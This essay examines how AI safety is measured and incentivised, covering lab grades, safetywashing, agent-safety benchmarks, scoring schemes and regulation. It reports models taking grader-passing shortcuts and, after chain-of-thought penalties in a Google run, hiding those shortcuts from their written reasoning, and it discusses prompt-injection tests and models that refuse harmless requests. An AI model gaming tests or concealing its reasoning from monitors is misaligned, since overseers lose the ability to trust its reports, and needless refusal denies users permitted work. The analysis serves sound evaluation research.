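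Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened earlier pledges to pause development. One of the experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, a B-. A top-ranked lab can weaken its commitments and keep its rank if its competitors weaken theirs too.

A company can also make first place sound better than it is by advertising its safety rank without its grade. Anthropic led five of the six domains with a C+ overall, and an expert called its plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". The experts also criticized its military work, including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran. Krishan (2026) opened *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* with this contrast.

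Journalists mostly mentioned the grades. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) calls the index a "safety ranking", but its headline is about the whole industry's failure, as is the headline of eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened promises, and Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, led with the worst grades of the previous edition. If the institute had ranked the companies without grading them, the press would have had a winner to report but no failures. Four articles are a small sample, but they suggest that absolute grades change what the public hears.

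### What labs report about their models

eWeek points out that a company's grade doesn't certify that any particular model is safe. To judge a particular model, buyers and regulators depend largely on the tests that labs report when they release it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also includes sections on tests by outsiders. Google compares many of the results with danger thresholds that it set itself.

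Labs choose different tests and set different thresholds, so their reports are hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had left out manipulation, and that xAI had no data on whether its models could do AI research. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help a person do harm. Outside testing varies too. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished their tests only after the company had been using a model widely for some time. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their testers.

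To get comparable scores, the institute used benchmarks from other organizations, in which every model at least takes the same test. These include two from Stanford and a set from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

### Safety scores that measure capability

A shared test can still measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests, such as mathematics and medical questions, and calculated one capability score per model, using the combination of tests on which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical,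 and Ren and colleagues regarded anything under 0.4 as low.

Ren and colleagues included Arena among the benchmarks they examined because researchers had used it to measure alignment with human preferences. Its correlation with capability was 0.62, and that of MT-Bench, a similar test, was 0.79. Two ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68. Ren and colleagues concluded that a lab could get a higher "alignment" score by training a bigger model, then present the increase as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

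A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will probably cause fewer accidents. But labs already have strong reasons to build more capable models, so adding such a benchmark to a leaderboard would give them little new reason to work on safety.

Later research has found safety tests whose scores barely correlate with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily AI agents choose harmful tools. The correlation between a model's safety on this test and its Arena score was about 0.10, so one explains about 1% of the variance in the other. This is consistent with the 2024 result, because pleasing a user and turning down a dangerous tool are different things, and only pleasing users depended much on capability.

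The results for agents are mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on several agent-safety benchmarks. More capable models tended to score better on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. These models tended to score worse on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, perhaps because a capable agent that accepts such a task is also better at finishing it. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, too low for the researchers to infer that the tests measured a single quality called safety.

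*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 134 models and eight benchmarks. A single safety score explained 47% of the variation, while three separate scores explained 77%. One of the three measured how strictly a model refused requests. Models that refused dangerous requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Another score, based partly on a test of truthfulness, was almost unrelated to strictness.

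A leaderboard that scores models only on dangerous requests can rank a useless model first. Suppose testers send each model 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the dangerous requests and 0% on the harmless ones. A model that refuses 90 of the dangerous requests and 10 of the harmless ones scores 90% on both, but it ranks lower if only the dangerous requests count.

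A lab that chooses its own benchmarks can pick ones that suit its model. Desai and colleagues warn against blaming the tests for this, since a concept such as fairness or honesty may have several unrelated parts. If so, one overall safety rank would depend heavily on how the evaluator weighted those parts, even if every test was good.

### When developers train on the measure

A measure of safety can stop working once developers train a model to do well on it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a shortcut that passes the automatic grader without solving the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning.

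Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone judging the model only by its reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest.

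The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any model it released. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that similar accidents at Anthropic could hide misbehaviour by its models.

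A leaderboard could give labs a reason to do deliberately what Google did by accident. If evaluators ranked models by how rarely their reasoning mentioned shortcuts, a lab could raise its rank by training its model not to mention them. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping some tests secret and by checking one kind of evidence against another, as Google did when it compared the solutions with the reasoning to measure the effect of its mistake.

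### Three ways to score four labs

Even accurate safety scores give labs different incentives depending on how an evaluator uses them. Suppose four labs have the following scores out of 100. The evaluator could rank the labs on safety, combine safety with capability in a weighted average, or set a pass mark of 70 for safety.

| Lab | Capability | Safety | Rank on safety | Composite (70% capability, 30% safety) | Pass mark of 70 |
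|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 3rd | 78.0 | fail |
| B | 85 | 60 | 2nd | 77.5 | fail |
| C | 75 | 66 | 1st | 72.3 | fail |
| D | 60 | 40 | 4th | 54.0 | fail |

No lab would move up the ranking by gaining five safety points if the other labs' scores stayed the same. Lab C could lose five points and stay first. If each of the four labs lost 20 points, the ranking wouldn't change.

A lab's composite score rises with any improvement in safety or capability. Five more safety points would add 1.5 points to any lab's composite, and would move B past A into first place. But B could also overtake A with one more point of capability. At these weights, one point of capability adds as much to the composite as two and a third points of safety. A lab that cuts its testing, loses two safety points and gains one capability point therefore raises its composite by 0.1 points. With equal weights,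 that trade would lower the lab's composite, but a lab could still offset a large loss of safety with a larger gain in capability.

A pass mark rules this out, because capability can't turn a fail into a pass. Lab C has the strongest reason to improve, since five more safety points would take it to 71. Once it has passed, it has no reason to go further, as with the minimum standards in the ESG benchmark model. Lab D is 30 points short and may not try if the only consequence of failing is some embarrassment. But if a lab can't release a model without passing, all four have a reason to reach 70, including A, the most capable.

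Labs close to the pass mark also have the most to gain from luck. Suppose C's true score is 66, but each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. C then has about a 21% chance of passing one test, and a 51% chance of passing at least one of three. Labs got the same advantage from testing many variants on Arena. Requiring a pass on all three tests would cut C's chance to about 1%, but a lab with a true score of 74 would then fail about half the time. An evaluator has to decide which mistake is worse, and for models that might cause a catastrophe, it is probably better to fail some safe ones than to pass an unsafe one.

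### Pass marks in law

An F from the Future of Life Institute carries no penalty, so xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral can go on selling their models. Governments can impose penalties. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect these models and restrict their sale, The Next Web reported that month. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large lab, the maximum fine is about 11 days' sales, so losing the European market is probably the more serious threat.

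These duties apply to a lab whatever its rivals do and wherever it ranks on Arena. But the Act sets no score that a model must reach. Companies mostly use their own safety frameworks to describe how much risk they will accept, and the Future of Life Institute found that these frameworks rarely contained measurable thresholds. A regulator can therefore show more easily that a lab skipped a test than that its model failed one. The institute also lists state laws in California, New York and Illinois that are in force or soon will be.

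Governments can also stop a model without any published standard. The institute notes that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Such an order can stop even a leading lab, but it doesn't set a safety standard for other labs' next models.
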